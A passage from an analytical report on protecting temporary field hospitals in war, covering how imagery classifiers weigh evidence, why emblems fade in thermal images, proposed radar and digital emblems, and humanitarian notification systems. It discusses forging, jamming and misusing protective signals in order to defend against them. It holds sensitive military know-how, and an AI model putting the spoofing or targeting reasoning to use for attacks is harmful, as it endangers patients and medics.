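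The 2 missed hospitals are in the most danger if planners treat the absence of an alarm as clearance to strike. The misses are also unlikely to be random, because a detector tends to miss unusual hospitals, such as one in a warehouse or one that shares a fence with a base.

#### One site beside a base

Suppose that among tented sites this close to a base, 50 are military for every one that is a hospital. The prior odds, which are the odds before anyone looks at the image, are therefore 50 to 1 for "military". The image then shows something that is ten times as common at hospitals as at military sites, perhaps a row of ambulances. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior odds by the strength of the evidence:

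50/1 × 1/10 = 5/1

The odds are still 5 to 1 that the tents are military, even though the evidence pointed clearly to a hospital. A classifier that reports only the most probable category will therefore report "military". That is a reasonable guess, but it leaves out the one-in-six chance that the tents are a hospital. The law sets no percentage at which an attack becomes permissible, but a chance that high of hitting a hospital is a strong reason to check again.

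In a place where hospitals and military camps were equally common, the same ambulances would make the odds 10 to 1 for "hospital". Near the base, a second clue of the same strength would bring the odds to 2 to 1 for "hospital" if the clues were independent, but often they are not. Ambulances and stretchers tend to appear together at military sick bays as well as at hospitals, so seeing both raises the odds by less than the hundredfold that two independent clues would give. A message from the hospital's staff could be far stronger evidence than anything in the image, because a barracks is much less likely to send one.

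The 50 to 1 figure may also be out of date if it comes from old records of the area. If the classifier instead learned it from its training images, users cannot see or correct it.

### What training data would be needed

A useful dataset would need examples that cover the ways real sites vary. The same field hospital looks different in snow, in mud and under summer trees. The site also changes from bare ground to trucks and half-raised tents, and after some weeks it is empty again except for tracks. Each image therefore needs a label for what the site was on that date. Christie and colleagues rejected OpenStreetMap as a direct source of labels partly because it may hold only one label for an area's current use, which does not fit a series of images from different years.

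The images should come from several sensors. *There is no data like more data* (2021), a survey of overhead datasets, recommends covering as many sensor types as possible. fMoW has only visible and near-infrared images, and a classifier trained on them would be of doubtful use to a drone crew with a thermal camera at night. An ideal dataset would include daylight, thermal and radar images of the same hospital taken within a few hours, so that differences between them come from the sensors and not from changes at the site.

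The fMoW tests showed why it matters which countries the images come from. The collection would need images of charities' clinics, civilian volunteers' tents and converted schools in the regions where wars are happening, even if it already had many images of the standard tents that a few wealthy armies use for their hospitals.

The most important images may be those of places that are not hospitals. If these show mainly farms and car parks, the classifier can succeed by learning to label any tents as a hospital, and it will then fail beside a military base. They should include places that look like field hospitals, above all military camps with the same tents, containers, generators and helicopter pads, but also supply depots and refugee settlements. Some of the hospitals pictured should be beside or inside military camps, with an outline marking the boundary between the two.

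People who knew each site should label its images. If annotators decide from the image which tents are medical, the dataset will contain only hospitals that are recognisable by sight, and the classifier will learn the annotators' assumptions. Disaster relief, military exercises and closed pandemic hospitals could provide confirmed sites without revealing the locations of hospitals now in use.

Developers also have to keep the test sites separate from the training sites, because otherwise the classifier may simply match the surroundings to those in its training images. Guthrie and colleagues divided the world into blocks 200 kilometres wide and assigned each block entirely to training, tuning or testing. Similarly, all images of a temporary hospital and the base next to it should go into the same set.

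The hardest part of testing a classifier could be finding enough sites. If it recognises 18 of 20 test hospitals, its score is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. With 180 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 85 to 94 per cent. These have to be 200 different hospitals, since a hundred photographs of the same tents would be little evidence of how well the classifier would recognise the next site.

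## Emblems that sensors and software can recognise

The staff of a field hospital can display the distinctive emblem, a plain red shape on white. Software should detect this more easily than it can infer that there are patients in the tents. But the emblem only helps if the sensor shows it. States adopted the red cross in 1864 to be seen with the naked eye, and many aircraft, drones and missiles now use infrared cameras, which may not show it.

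### Why a red cross disappears in a thermal image

An ordinary camera shows the cross because red paint and white cloth reflect different colours of light. A thermal camera records infrared radiation instead of colour and produces a picture of warm and cool areas. Loye (1997), an ICRC technical adviser, explains in *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras* that the red and white parts of a standard emblem have the same temperature, so the cross does not show up.

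What reaches the camera from a surface is roughly

signal = e × (radiation from a perfect emitter at the surface's temperature) + (1 − e) × (radiation arriving from the surroundings)

where e, the emissivity, lies between 0 and 1. Cloth and ordinary paint have a high emissivity at these wavelengths whatever their colour, so the first term dominates. One way to make the cross visible without heating it is to lower e. The ICRC tried this with adhesive tape that strongly reflects thermal infrared. On a roof, such tape mostly reflects the sky, which is usually much colder than the ground, so the cross looks cold against the cloth.

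Suppose the flag is at 10 °C, and its cloth has an emissivity of 0.95 and its tape 0.3. Under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −40 °C, the tape looks about 30 degrees colder than the cloth. Under low cloud at 5 °C, the difference shrinks to about 3 degrees. A film of dew also weakens the effect, because water emits thermal infrared well.

These values are invented, but the ICRC's trials had similar results. In March 1995 a helicopter crew with an infrared camera struggled to identify small taped crosses on a lifeboat in continuous rain under thick cloud. In November the ICRC put four taped flags, from 2 to 10 metres across, on a roof. An aircraft's infrared camera showed crosses by day and by night, but dew made them fainter and their visibility depended heavily on size. Loye gives no distances for these flights.

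### How far away the emblem is visible

*Visibility of the distinctive emblem on medical establishments, units, and transports* (Cauderay, 1990) reports an earlier series of trials that did record distances. The ICRC ran them with the Swiss armed forces and a British lifeboat charity in 1989 and 1990.

| Emblem | How people observed it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m red cross flag | Naked eye, from the air, fair weather | No longer visible at 5,000 m |
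| 5 m red cross flag | Naked eye, from the air, fair weather | No longer recognisable at 3,000 m |
| 3 m red crescent flag | Naked eye, from the air, fair weather | Barely discernible at 2,000 m |
| 1 m emblem on an ambulance | Naked eye, from the air, fair weather | Not visible at 1,000 m, the shortest distance tried |
| 2 m red crosses on a lifeboat | From the air | Recognisable up to about 700 m |
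| 1 m boards | Image intensifier, from the ground, dark and rainy night | Most recognisable up to 200 m |
| 1 m boards | Thermal camera, from the ground, same night | Cross or crescent invisible even at 50 m |

The fair-weather results are close to the best case, since Cauderay estimates that such conditions occur on only about one day in five. Other things being equal, the red crescent was much harder to recognise than the red cross. A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 3,000 metres in 12 seconds, which leaves its pilot little time to notice a five-metre flag and break off. A crew releasing a glide bomb from tens of kilometres away would never see the flag.

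The best paint for an emblem depends on the sensor. An image intensifier amplifies faint light, including some near-infrared. In one test, a fluorescent red cross on a board was visible to the naked eye, but the intensifier showed only a shiny white square. A cross in ordinary red paint was much easier to see. The testers also tried warming the boards with car headlights, but the thermal camera showed only a brighter patch. On ambulances, engine heat hid the crosses.

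Emblems also need to be large to be recognisable in satellite images. The cross on the ten-metre flag was 7.3 metres across, or about 15 pixels wide in an image where each pixel covers half a metre. A one-metre emblem on an ambulance would be two pixels wide in the same image, which is too few to form a cross.

### The rules in Annex I

The ICRC ran the 1989–90 trials to prepare for a meeting of technical experts, who then proposed changes to the technical rules on identification in Annex I of Additional Protocol I. The amended text took effect in March 1994 and is available as the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Annex I to the Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* (1996).

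Annex I sets no minimum size for the emblem, which must be "as large as appropriate under the circumstances". Whenever possible, medical units should display it on a flat surface, on flags or in another way that suits the terrain, so that it is visible from as far away and from as many directions as possible. The amendment added "in particular from the air", which is not in the 1977 version in the ICRC's treaty database. At night or in poor visibility, staff may light the emblem. They may also make it from materials that technical instruments can detect, which includes thermal tape, but they are not required to use it.

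The only specific instruction on materials is that the red part should be painted over black primer, especially to help infrared instruments. The primer probably helps image intensifiers more than thermal cameras. One board in the trials had red paint on a black base, and its cross, like those on the other boards, was invisible to the thermal camera.

Annex I also provides for light, radio and radar signals, but mainly for vehicles, ships and aircraft. The radio message, for example, gives the number of vehicles and the intended route. A tented hospital could still use a new kind of beacon, because Article 1 invites the parties to agree on additional signals that use new technology. However, the article does not require any army to build weapons that can receive those signals.

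### The cross-frequency emblem

A group at Helmut Schmidt University, the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, has proposed a protective emblem that sensors and software can recognise. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues outlined the idea in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), and *A next-generation protective emblem* (2024) developed it in the ICRC's journal, with funding from the German defence ministry. The group was concerned with weapons that strike so far from their operators that nobody sees what is at the point of impact.

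For a hospital in a fixed place, the 2024 version works as follows:

1. A radar beacon at the hospital constantly transmits the hospital's position and a secure code.
2. An approaching weapon receives the signal and uses satellite navigation to work out where it is in relation to the hospital.
3. The weapon queries a database to check that a protected facility is on record at that position and that the code is authentic.
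4. The weapon sends a radio signal to an electronic tag at the hospital, and the tag replies.
5. On receiving the reply, the weapon abandons the attack and steers out of the protected zone.

Hinck and colleagues estimate that the exchange could begin up to 30 seconds before a missile arrives, enough time to abort and perhaps to start an evacuation. The tag would reply much later, because the 2023 version gives such tags a range of up to about 2 kilometres, which a missile flying at 250 metres a second covers in eight seconds. Many tags have a far shorter range, and walls or other radio traffic can block their signals.

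#### When one link fails

| What fails | Possible cause | What information the weapon still has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The beacon | Generator failure, damage or jamming | None, so the check never starts |
| The weapon's own position | Jammed satellite navigation | A code and a position, but no way to relate them to its course |
| The database query | No data link, or nobody has registered the hospital | A claim of protection that it cannot verify |
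| The tag's reply | Interference, walls or too little time | A valid database entry, without confirmation at close range |

Hinck and colleagues suggest that a person could step in when a case is unclear, such as when a database query fails, or could always take part in the decision to abort. They do not settle what the weapon should do if it cannot reach anyone. This is a serious gap because the weapon may need the same data link to reach both the database and its operator. At Kunduz, the gunship's data link failed hours before the attack.

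If all four links must work and each does so 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the weapon will complete the check for a real hospital only 81 per cent of the time. Designers could instead make the weapon hold its attack if it receives any one signal. Hospitals would be safer, but a forger would need to fake only one signal.

#### What exists and what is only proposed

Radio tags, satellite navigation and digital certificates exist, and armed forces already use electronic identification to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. But neither version of the proposal reports a prototype or field trial of the combined system, and the ranges given are approximate figures for each separate technology. The ICRC, by contrast, built its taped crosses and tested them by having aircraft fly over them.

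The 2024 article also suggests arranging a field hospital's tents or containers in the shape of a cross. Some cruise missiles navigate by comparing radar altimeter measurements of the terrain below with a stored map, and such a missile might recognise the cross as a shape it must not attack. The layout would need no power, but it is also untested.

### A tented clinic with one generator

Suppose a charity has an afternoon to put up six tents near a front line, with one small generator for lights, a vaccine fridge and an oxygen machine. Displaying the emblem is the easy part if someone has packed it, but the Red Cross equipment catalogue lists a set of emblem markings as an optional item in a module for a 50-bed hospital. A ten-metre flag would not fit flat on a tent six metres wide, so staff would have to lay it on the ground and keep vehicles and mud off it. Lighting the flag at night would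 need a little electricity, while thermal tape would need none.

The beacon is much harder. It has to transmit constantly, and neither version of the proposal gives its power use, cost or installation time. The charity would also need a code and a database entry before the equipment was any use. If registration took as long as the US no-strike list's update after Kunduz, the clinic would be missing from the database for its first three weeks.

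The five-step check does not work for an aid station that moves every few days, because the database cannot hold a fixed position for it. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge this problem with mobile units and propose instead putting a radio tag on every portable weapon, so that an attacking system can treat people without tags as protected. Every manufacturer would have to take part, and every existing weapon would need a tag. The scheme could also fail at a lawful aid station, because the tagged rifles of its medics and sentries would make the station look like a fighting unit.

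In its first days, this clinic would do better with a large taped flag and a message giving the warring parties its location. A beacon could be worth adding if the clinic stays for weeks and the enemy has weapons that can receive the signal. Medics who hide their emblem for fear of attack, as many do in Ukraine, are unlikely to want to broadcast their position by radar.

### Software that looks for existing emblems

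A simpler idea is to change the weapon and leave the hospital's equipment as it is. In 2009, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed that an autonomous weapon's rules should forbid it to fire at any structure, vehicle or person displaying a red cross or red crescent. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* points out that this assumes the weapon's sensors and software can find and identify the emblem.

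In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, the Australian researchers Galliott and Scholz (2018) argue for what they call minimally-just autonomy. The AI would only prevent attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people signalling surrender, and would never decide that an attack should go ahead. Galliott argues that fears about speculative AI have hindered efforts to make today's weapons comply better with the law.

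The paper by Devitt and colleagues, which Scholz co-wrote, contrasts this "MinAI" with a "MaxAI" that would also judge when lethal force is right. A MaxAI would have to weigh military advantage against civilian deaths, which is a much broader task than recognising a red cross. Devitt and colleagues consider it a hard and perhaps remote goal for a machine.

They illustrate it with Faster R-CNN, a widely used program that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. In a video of a mobile military hospital, the program marked tents, trucks and red crosses. When the box around a cross lay inside the box around a tent, the system could infer that the cross was on the tent. The demonstration is useful because the site was a temporary medical facility. But it includes no accuracy figures, so it does not show how often the detector would miss an emblem at a greater distance, in bad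 weather or on a folded flag.

In February 2023, CNA, Larry Lewis's research organisation, proposed a milder version in which the software alerts the operator or the chain of command. CNA's support is not fully independent, because Lewis co-wrote the Australian paper with Devitt and Scholz. When the detector is wrong, an alert is less disruptive than an automatic stop, but a crew can overlook it or explain it away.

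Devitt and colleagues call emblem-detection software a safety net because it gives people a chance to correct a mistake without replacing anything they would do anyway. That is true only if people keep checking as carefully as before and do not treat the absence of an alert as clearance. Training could reduce this risk, and an army could also require a weapon to pass an emblem-detection test before accepting it.

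Recognition software is also limited by what the sensor captures. CNA notes that military sensors increasingly work in the infrared, where crews are more likely to miss a coloured emblem. It offers this as a reason to add recognition software, but the software cannot find a cross that does not appear in the thermal image. At Kunduz, an emblem detector would probably have found nothing, because the hospital displayed MSF's flags and no red cross, and the crew was using night sensors. At Abs, a detector might have helped if the roof markings included a recognised emblem and the aircraft had a suitable camera.

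### Misuse, forgery and jamming

Fighters could put a red cross on an ammunition depot to deter attacks. Article 53 of the First Geneva Convention prohibits anyone not entitled to the emblem from using it, but people have misused it throughout its history. Hinck and colleagues think a digital emblem would be more tempting to abuse because it could stop an attack automatically. Even a short pause for human review might give the defenders time to shoot the weapon down.

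Abuse of a radio emblem would also be harder to expose than abuse of a painted one. Someone who sees a red cross on a depot can often tell that it does not belong there and can photograph it, but a radio signal cannot be photographed. A drone with poor communications might turn away in response to a false signal without its operators ever finding out.

Their remedy is a digital certificate, like those that browsers use to check websites. A trusted authority signs each certificate and can later revoke it. They considered a blockchain, a shared ledger without a central authority, but judged it too complex and preferred a neutral body such as the ICRC. That body would then have to verify that each certified site was medical, which is hard to do for newly erected tents in a war zone.

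If the authority revoked all of a party's emblem certificates because some had been abused, the party's genuine hospitals would lose their signal but keep their legal protection. Programming a weapon to treat a revoked certificate as permission to attack would therefore misapply the law.

Devitt and colleagues propose new legal restrictions on deliberately triggering protective software. These would be linked to the existing ban on perfidy, which is betraying an enemy's trust in legal protection to kill, injure or capture. They expect accidental false stops to be infrequent but cite no measurements. The new restrictions would give armies grounds to punish a commander who hid fighters behind a false emblem, but would not help a drone crew decide whether an emblem was genuine.

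#### Copied codes and the hospital next to a base

Someone could record a hospital's code and transmit it from elsewhere. In the 2023 version, the weapon works out the transmitter's position, so a copied code sent from a distant depot would not match the database. In the 2024 version, the hospital transmits its own position, and a forger could copy that too, so the database check alone would not catch the forgery. The tag's reply might reveal it if the tag had to sign a new number each time. But a full certificate takes one to two kilobytes, and a passive tag, which has no battery, holds about one kilobyte, so designers would have to shrink the certificate or use a tag with more memory.

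A genuine beacon raises a further problem when the hospital is 200 metres from a base, because neither version specifies the size of the protected zone. A zone extending 500 metres from the beacon would cover part of the base and protect the army there without any forgery, while one extending 50 metres may leave out some of the hospital's own tents. The beacon would need to transmit the hospital's outline as well as a point.

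#### Jamming, cost and attackers who do not take part

Of the objections to beacons, jamming has the weakest answer. An enemy can jam the beacon deliberately, and the hospital's own side may jam it accidentally while trying to stop drones. Hinck and colleagues propose spreading the emblem across several frequencies and technologies, which would help against bad weather or a single jammer but not against an army that jams most of the spectrum. Jamming would not stop a camera from detecting a painted cross.

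New weapons would need several sensors and a secure link to the database, and armies would have to retrofit or retire old ones. The articles do not estimate the cost. Small drones that drop grenades are especially unsuited to this system because a falling grenade has no sensor and cannot change course. Emblem-recognising software is easier to add to a drone that already has a camera, though drones and missiles often have little computing power to spare.

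An attacker could also leave out the receiver. Hinck and colleagues note that an army could install the feature, disable it and blame a software fault. They see international agreement as the answer, but doubt that every manufacturer and government would comply. Partial adoption could still prevent some mistaken strikes, though not deliberate ones.

### Holding fire when an emblem appears

A detected emblem is stronger evidence than a missing one. In the earlier example, the tented sites near a base include 50 military sites for every hospital. Suppose a detector reports an emblem at 30 per cent of hospitals, since many display none or display one that the sensor cannot show, and at 1 per cent of military sites, through error or misuse. These figures are also invented.

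If the detector reports an emblem, the odds fall from 50 to 1 for "military" to about 1.7 to 1:

50/1 × 1/30 ≈ 1.7/1

The site now has a chance of more than one in three of being a hospital. If the detector reports nothing, the odds rise only to about 71 to 1:

50/1 × 99/70 ≈ 71/1

The chance of a hospital has fallen from one in 51 to about one in 72, which is little reason to attack. If a thermal camera cannot show an untaped cross at all, not seeing an emblem would not change that chance.

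A missing emblem does not prove that a facility lacks legal protection, because the emblem only signals that protection. A clinic may display no emblem because its commander ordered the emblem hidden, no authority has yet authorised its use, or the wind blew down the flag.

Holding fire can be temporary. Someone has to check whether staff left the flag behind when a clinic closed, or whether fighters are using it as cover. If the attacker concludes that fighters are misusing a real clinic, the pause also leaves time to give the required warning.

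## Shared records of where medical sites are and when

An aircrew that already knows where a field hospital is does not have to recognise its emblem. The crew usually knows because the people who run the hospital, or someone acting for them, sent notification of its location. Such a notification can stay accurate for decades if the hospital is permanent, but may be wrong within weeks if it is tented. An attacker can judge whether the notification is still accurate only if the record includes dates.

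### How notification works

The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC) describes the usual procedure in *Humanitarian Notification Systems (HNS)* (2024). An aid organisation sends the coordinates and a description of its site to the United Nations, normally to the Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA). OCHA forwards them to a contact point agreed with each warring party, which ideally acknowledges them. Taking part is voluntary. The ICRC and MSF always deal with warring parties directly, according to Chatham House, and MSF gives its locations only as the last step in talks about its presence and safety.

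OCHA has published detailed instructions for Yemen, where its system has informed the Saudi-led coalition since April 2015. Training slides from 2022, OCHA's *Humanitarian Notification System* (2023), set out the route:

1. The aid organisation fills in forms on an online platform.
2. OCHA's liaison team in Riyadh reviews the forms, numbers the notification by hand, adds a cover letter and emails everything to a coalition committee.
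3. The committee usually replies within 24 hours.

The coalition must then get the information to its planners and pilots. This step failed at Kunduz, and an acknowledgement from the committee (EHOC) does not show that planners and pilots have the information. The platform also has status labels for messages that fail earlier, including "No EHOC Response", "Was not Received by EHOC" and "EHOC System Down".

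OCHA's *The Humanitarian Notification System* requires aid organisations to verify their own data before submitting the form, but rules out verification by OCHA. Errors are easy to make. The training slides call for coordinates in degrees, minutes and seconds, then add that decimal degrees are preferred. If someone types a latitude of 15 degrees 30 minutes as 15.30 instead of 15.50, the hospital appears on the map 22 kilometres from its true location.

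*When Security Risk Management and Technology Collide* (Grace, 2023) reports on interviews with people who had used such systems in several wars. They described wrong coordinates being sent to armed forces and notifications that were difficult or impossible to update. Some systems did not make clear who would ultimately receive the data.

#### How long an update takes

A tented hospital in Yemen could fall under either of two notification procedures. One covers a "temporary venue", which is a place that an aid organisation uses for a stated period and can be an "open area". The other is a permanent list for sites such as offices, warehouses and hospitals.

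| Procedure | Notice or delay | Dates in the entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary venue | 48 hours, or 24 in an emergency (the slides add two hours for OCHA's own work) | Start and end |
| Permanent list | OCHA sends changes every two weeks, and they usually take effect 48 hours later | Start, but the site stays until someone asks to remove it |

If staff notify the coalition on the day they open, and it needs 48 hours' notice, a hospital that stays for 17 days is covered for 15 of them and an aid station that stays for three days is covered for one. On the permanent list, the same hospital might be covered only on its last day if it opened just after the fortnightly deadline. OCHA's *No Strike List Guidelines* describes weekly submissions instead, which would cut the longest wait to about nine days. Staff who know their next location can give notice before they move, but Ukrainian medics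 driven out of one aid station by bombing could not.

New organisations wait longer because they must send a summary of who they are two weeks before their first notification. A new volunteer group that opens a clinic overnight could treat patients for two weeks before it is allowed to report the address.

Entries also remain after sites close. NRC finds that aid organisations are quicker to add a site than to remove it, partly because removal is less urgent and because they fear that a delisted building will be more exposed to attack. A list full of closed sites gives an armed force reason to distrust all of it. NRC also advises against the name "no-strike list" because it suggests that anything not on the list is a legitimate target.

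### Whether armed forces spare notified sites

Notification does not guarantee safety. The coalition struck MSF's cholera centre at Abs. The Global Observatory's *Improving “Notification” Critical to Safe Humanitarian Work* (2019) reports that the coalition had received the centre's coordinates every week for over two months beforehand.

In Gaza, a strike on Al Awda Hospital, a permanent facility, killed three doctors in November 2023, two of whom worked for MSF. Farge, writing for Reuters, reports that MSF said it had shared the hospital's coordinates with the Israeli authorities the day before and had regularly told the warring parties that the hospital was working. Israeli forces also fired on an MSF water truck in Gaza City in September 2025, although MSF had shared its route and schedule in advance (MSF, 2025).

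There is less evidence about temporary sites. In April 2025 an Israeli air strike hit the northern gate of the Kuwaiti Field Hospital, among tent camps in southern Gaza, killing a medic and wounding ten others. CBS News' *Israeli strike hits Gaza hospital* (2025) does not report whether anyone had notified Israel of the site, and the Israeli military had not commented. The strike therefore does not show whether notification would have helped.

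At other sites, the location was not in doubt. On 12 November 2026 an Israeli strike on the surgical wing of Nasser Hospital, one of the best-known buildings in southern Gaza, killed six people, including a surgeon and a 13-year-old boy. The Israeli military said it was aiming at a Hamas commander who had turned the hospital into a headquarters, but he was not among the dead, according to WBJB's *An Israeli strike on a Gaza hospital kills 6 people* (2026). The hospital's director said no warning came before the attack, while the army said it had warned several times that military activity there must stop. Arab News' *An Israeli strike on a hospital highlights the devastation* adds that Israel provided no evidence for its claim about the commander. It also reports that MSF had suspended most of its work at Nasser for some months earlier in the year because of masked armed men inside. Better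 location records would not settle this dispute, which is about misuse and warnings.

The World Health Organization has documented more than 1,050 attacks on health facilities in Gaza, but this total does not separate notified sites from the rest. Measuring the effect of notification would require knowing how many notified sites escaped attack and comparing notified sites with similar ones that nobody had reported. Even then, notification could look less effective than it is, because organisations may be more likely to notify in the most dangerous places.

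Some aid workers think notification helps. One told Grace that the system in Yemen had "probably saved some humanitarian lives", but another called it chaotic and said it restricted their access. Both views seem reasonable. Notification can prevent a mistaken attack, but it may also guide a deliberate one, which is why many Ukrainian medics would not send their coordinates.

### PAUSE and the Whiteflag protocol

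The paper by Devitt and colleagues includes a design for a faster system, called PAUSE (Protected Assurance Understanding Situation & Entities). Armed forces, aid organisations and civilians would all contribute reports, and each organisation's software would combine them into a current map of protected sites. The reports would use the format of the Whiteflag protocol, an open standard that one of the paper's authors, Timo Schless, helped to develop.

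Whiteflag has a fixed set of message types. A hospital would send a "protective sign" to mark itself, and could add a status signal, an emergency signal, a request for a ceasefire or a line of free text. Because the messages are standardised, a targeting computer could read them without waiting for a person to open an email and copy the coordinates. The sender writes the message to a blockchain, so readers can verify who sent it, nobody can change it unnoticed, and an army cannot later deny that it existed.

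Senders can encrypt messages so that only chosen parties can read them, using either a key that two parties negotiate automatically or a set of keys shared by a larger group. A sender can also hide its identity from everyone outside the group. These measures protect a hospital from eavesdroppers. Email does not remove the risk of eavesdropping, and OCHA warned aid organisations in Iraq that a third party might intercept what they submitted over the internet.

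Encryption does not resolve the medics' dilemma, however. An army needs the key to use the message to avoid a hospital, but an army the hospital distrusts can use the same message to attack it. The permanent record would at least make it harder for a commander to claim ignorance afterwards.

A verified sender can also be wrong, or lie. PAUSE would therefore compare reports from different sources. TIDY, a scheme that Devitt and colleagues describe, gives less weight to sources that have been unreliable before and groups sources likely to make the same mistake, so ten messages from members of one militia would count for much less than ten independent reports. If a camera program labelled a hospital as a barracks, a message from the hospital could prompt an operator to look again.

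Whiteflag has been developed further than PAUSE, which as a whole remained a concept. The consultancy Capgemini reported on a simulation in December 2018, and the developers ran tests on a trial version of the Ethereum blockchain. Devitt and colleagues put the protocol at level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness. They report that it works technically and that people consider it useful, but that it still needs operational tests and safe integration with existing systems.

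Nobody can delete a blockchain message, so a temporary hospital that moves must send a new one, and every reader's software has to treat the new message as replacing the old one. If a connection breaks, the network updates the disconnected copy of the ledger when the link returns. This preserves evidence for an inquiry, but an update that arrived late would not have helped the crew at Kunduz.

### Connecting aid organisations to military surveillance

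A different proposal would let aid organisations send site data directly to the software that armed forces use to analyse surveillance. An organisation would log in with credentials that the armed force had issued and signed, or the system would trust no user by default and check every request. The organisation could then submit a hospital's location in more detail than an emailed form allows.

The software would next try to confirm the claim. It could compare the location with satellite images and the positions of intercepted phone calls, look for geotagged photographs on the web, and search written intelligence reports for mentions of the hospital. It would then notify the organisation whether it had accepted the data. Supporters believe this would be much quicker than having human analysts check the claim, and would give aid organisations some assurance that their message had been received.

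The armed force could read everything the organisation sent, and perhaps learn more by combining it with other data. A charity that supplies data directly to one side's intelligence system may look less neutral to the other side. The connection also gives hackers another way into the armed force's systems, and an enemy could use it to submit false hospital records. Supporters acknowledge these objections but argue that armed forces are still obliged to build such an interface or something that does the same job. So far the interface has only been outlined, with no prototype or trial.

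The automatic check is also weakest for the sites that most need it. Its supporters cite the example of an ICRC surgical hospital, which image recognition could confirm if the hospital followed the marking standards. The software would have almost nothing to recognise in an image of an unmarked cellar clinic, and a new hospital would be missing from any image taken before it opened. If the system treated a failed match as evidence of a false report, it would reject true reports. A safer design would keep the notification, label it "not yet confirmed" and request a newer image.

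### What became of USAID's system

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) came closest to building such a record for real wars when it funded a prototype notification system, built by the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The system was meant to reduce data errors, need fewer staff and adapt quickly to a new conflict. CNA's *Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict* (2022) proposed feeding this kind of information into military data links and operators' displays, because a no-strike list alone was too narrow. Stanford Law School's *Humanitarian Notification Systems* describes a guidebook that the partners gave USAID when their work ended in January 2023, and leaves open whether anyone would adopt the prototype.

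In 2023 CNA wrote that USAID was leading the development of the Human Security Information System (HSIS), which was probably the same project or its successor. Organisations would report medical sites and other civilian objects themselves or through a trusted agent. A blockchain would limit access to the intended parties and record every change. Armed forces would import the data directly, including over Link 16, a network that many Western aircraft and ships use to share tactical data. This might have put the Kunduz hospital on the gunship's screen if the data had arrived before the link failed.

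The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025. PBS's *Almost all USAID workers will be pulled off the job worldwide* reports that direct employees overseas had 30 days to return home and that contractors would lose their jobs. Gulf News' *Convoys could be exposed to US military strikes* reports that the closure also ended a system that alerted the Pentagon to aid activity in war zones. The system had passed on hundreds of notifications about Yemen alone in a typical month.

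The end of the alert system does not prove that HSIS ended too, because the alert system was about a decade old and HSIS was still in development in 2023. There seems to be no public evidence that armed forces ever used HSIS, and no announcement that it was cancelled. It very likely ended with the agency that led it, although another department or contractor may still have the software.

### The Red Cross digital emblem

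The ICRC is also developing a digital emblem that would mark the computers, networks and data of medical services and Red Cross organisations, so that someone carrying out a cyber operation could recognise and avoid them. It differs from the radio and radar emblem that Hinck and colleagues proposed.

For now, the digital emblem does not replace notification. Marking a field hospital's server would not show a pilot where the tents are, and the server might even be in another country. It is unclear whether the technical standards being developed for the emblem will extend to physical sites. If they do, the method for proving that an emblem is genuine could be useful, but the emblem would still need to carry the site's location, outline and dates.

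### What a record of a temporary hospital needs

The systems above mostly concern how to send a message, but the database that receives it must also be able to store each fact. Its ontology (the kinds of objects, properties and relations it can represent) determines whether a planner can find out that a hospital occupies one corner of a base for 17 days.

In an invented example, an army's medical service opens a tented hospital on a base's sports ground on 3 March and plans to move it on 20 March. It tells the other side through a neutral go-between.

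| Property | Entry for the hospital | What could go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Footprint | Outline of the sports ground, 100 by 60 metres | A single point at the gate leaves out the surgical tents |
| Function | Treating the wounded | "Tents" could mean a barracks |
| Start and planned end | 3 March to 20 March | Nobody knows when to check again |
| Source | Message from the army's medical service | Planners cannot judge the claim or ask questions |
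| Date entered | 5 March | Investigators cannot tell what a planner could have known |
| Date last confirmed | 9 March | A forgotten entry looks the same as a fresh one |
| Confidence | High for the location, medium for the outline | A rough sketch looks like a survey |
| Controlling party | The army's medical service | An attacker may not know whom to warn about alleged misuse |
| Relations | Inside the base, walled off from the vehicle park | The hospital inherits the base's label, or the base inherits the hospital's |

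"Inside" and "walled off from" have to be separate relations because both can be true of the same site, as they were of the clinic at Minab. Neither determines a site's legal status. A wall makes it more likely that the site is used separately, but an army can also put a wall round an ammunition store. A third relation, "moved to", would link the hospital's old entry to its new one.

US targeting doctrine divides no-strike sites into two broad categories, one that includes civilian and military medical facilities and another that covers sites such as civilian housing and public utilities. The tented hospital belongs in the first, but the category alone doesn't show when the site opened, how far it extends or who last checked it. The database may have fields for some of this, but at Minab the correct information was in a different system from the one planners used.

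A published ontology for estimating collateral damage is much more detailed, but has a different purpose. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations*, model attacks on an enemy's AI systems. Their ontology has four parts:

ontology = (C, A, R, I)

C is the set of classes, A their attributes, R the relations between individual objects, and I the individual objects and data values. For the field hospital, "temporary medical facility" would be a class, "planned end" an attribute, "inside" a relation, and the hospital itself an individual object.

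Maathuis and Cools include time as the duration of damage, which can be short, medium or long term, but none of the attributes they describe records when a site was in use or when it was last confirmed. The relations they describe between entities are more useful. In their worked example, a cyberattack on a military system might interrupt services at civilian hospitals that share its data infrastructure. An ontology for field hospitals could similarly use relations such as "inside" and "walled off from" to find patients whom a strike on a military base might reach.

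Their rules show how such a database could prompt action and how a badly chosen threshold could fail. One rule calls for steps to reduce the damage if its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "Severe". The earlier calculation for tents beside a base left a one-in-six chance (about 0.17) that they were a hospital. Even if a strike were certain to destroy the tents, that probability would be too low for the rule to apply, so a rule for possible medical sites needs a far lower threshold.

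### The hospital on 10 and 25 March

Suppose the latest satellite image of the base dates from 1 March, two days before the hospital opened, and shows an empty sports ground. One planner queries the database on 10 March, when the hospital is full, and another queries it on 25 March, five days after the hospital left. The hospital has not reported its departure.

| Type of record | Answer on 10 March | Answer on 25 March |
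| --- | --- | --- |
| Single label, never changed | Military | Military |
| Single label, changed after the notification | Hospital | Hospital |
| Dated record | Medical, last confirmed 9 March | Unknown, medical use planned until 20 March |

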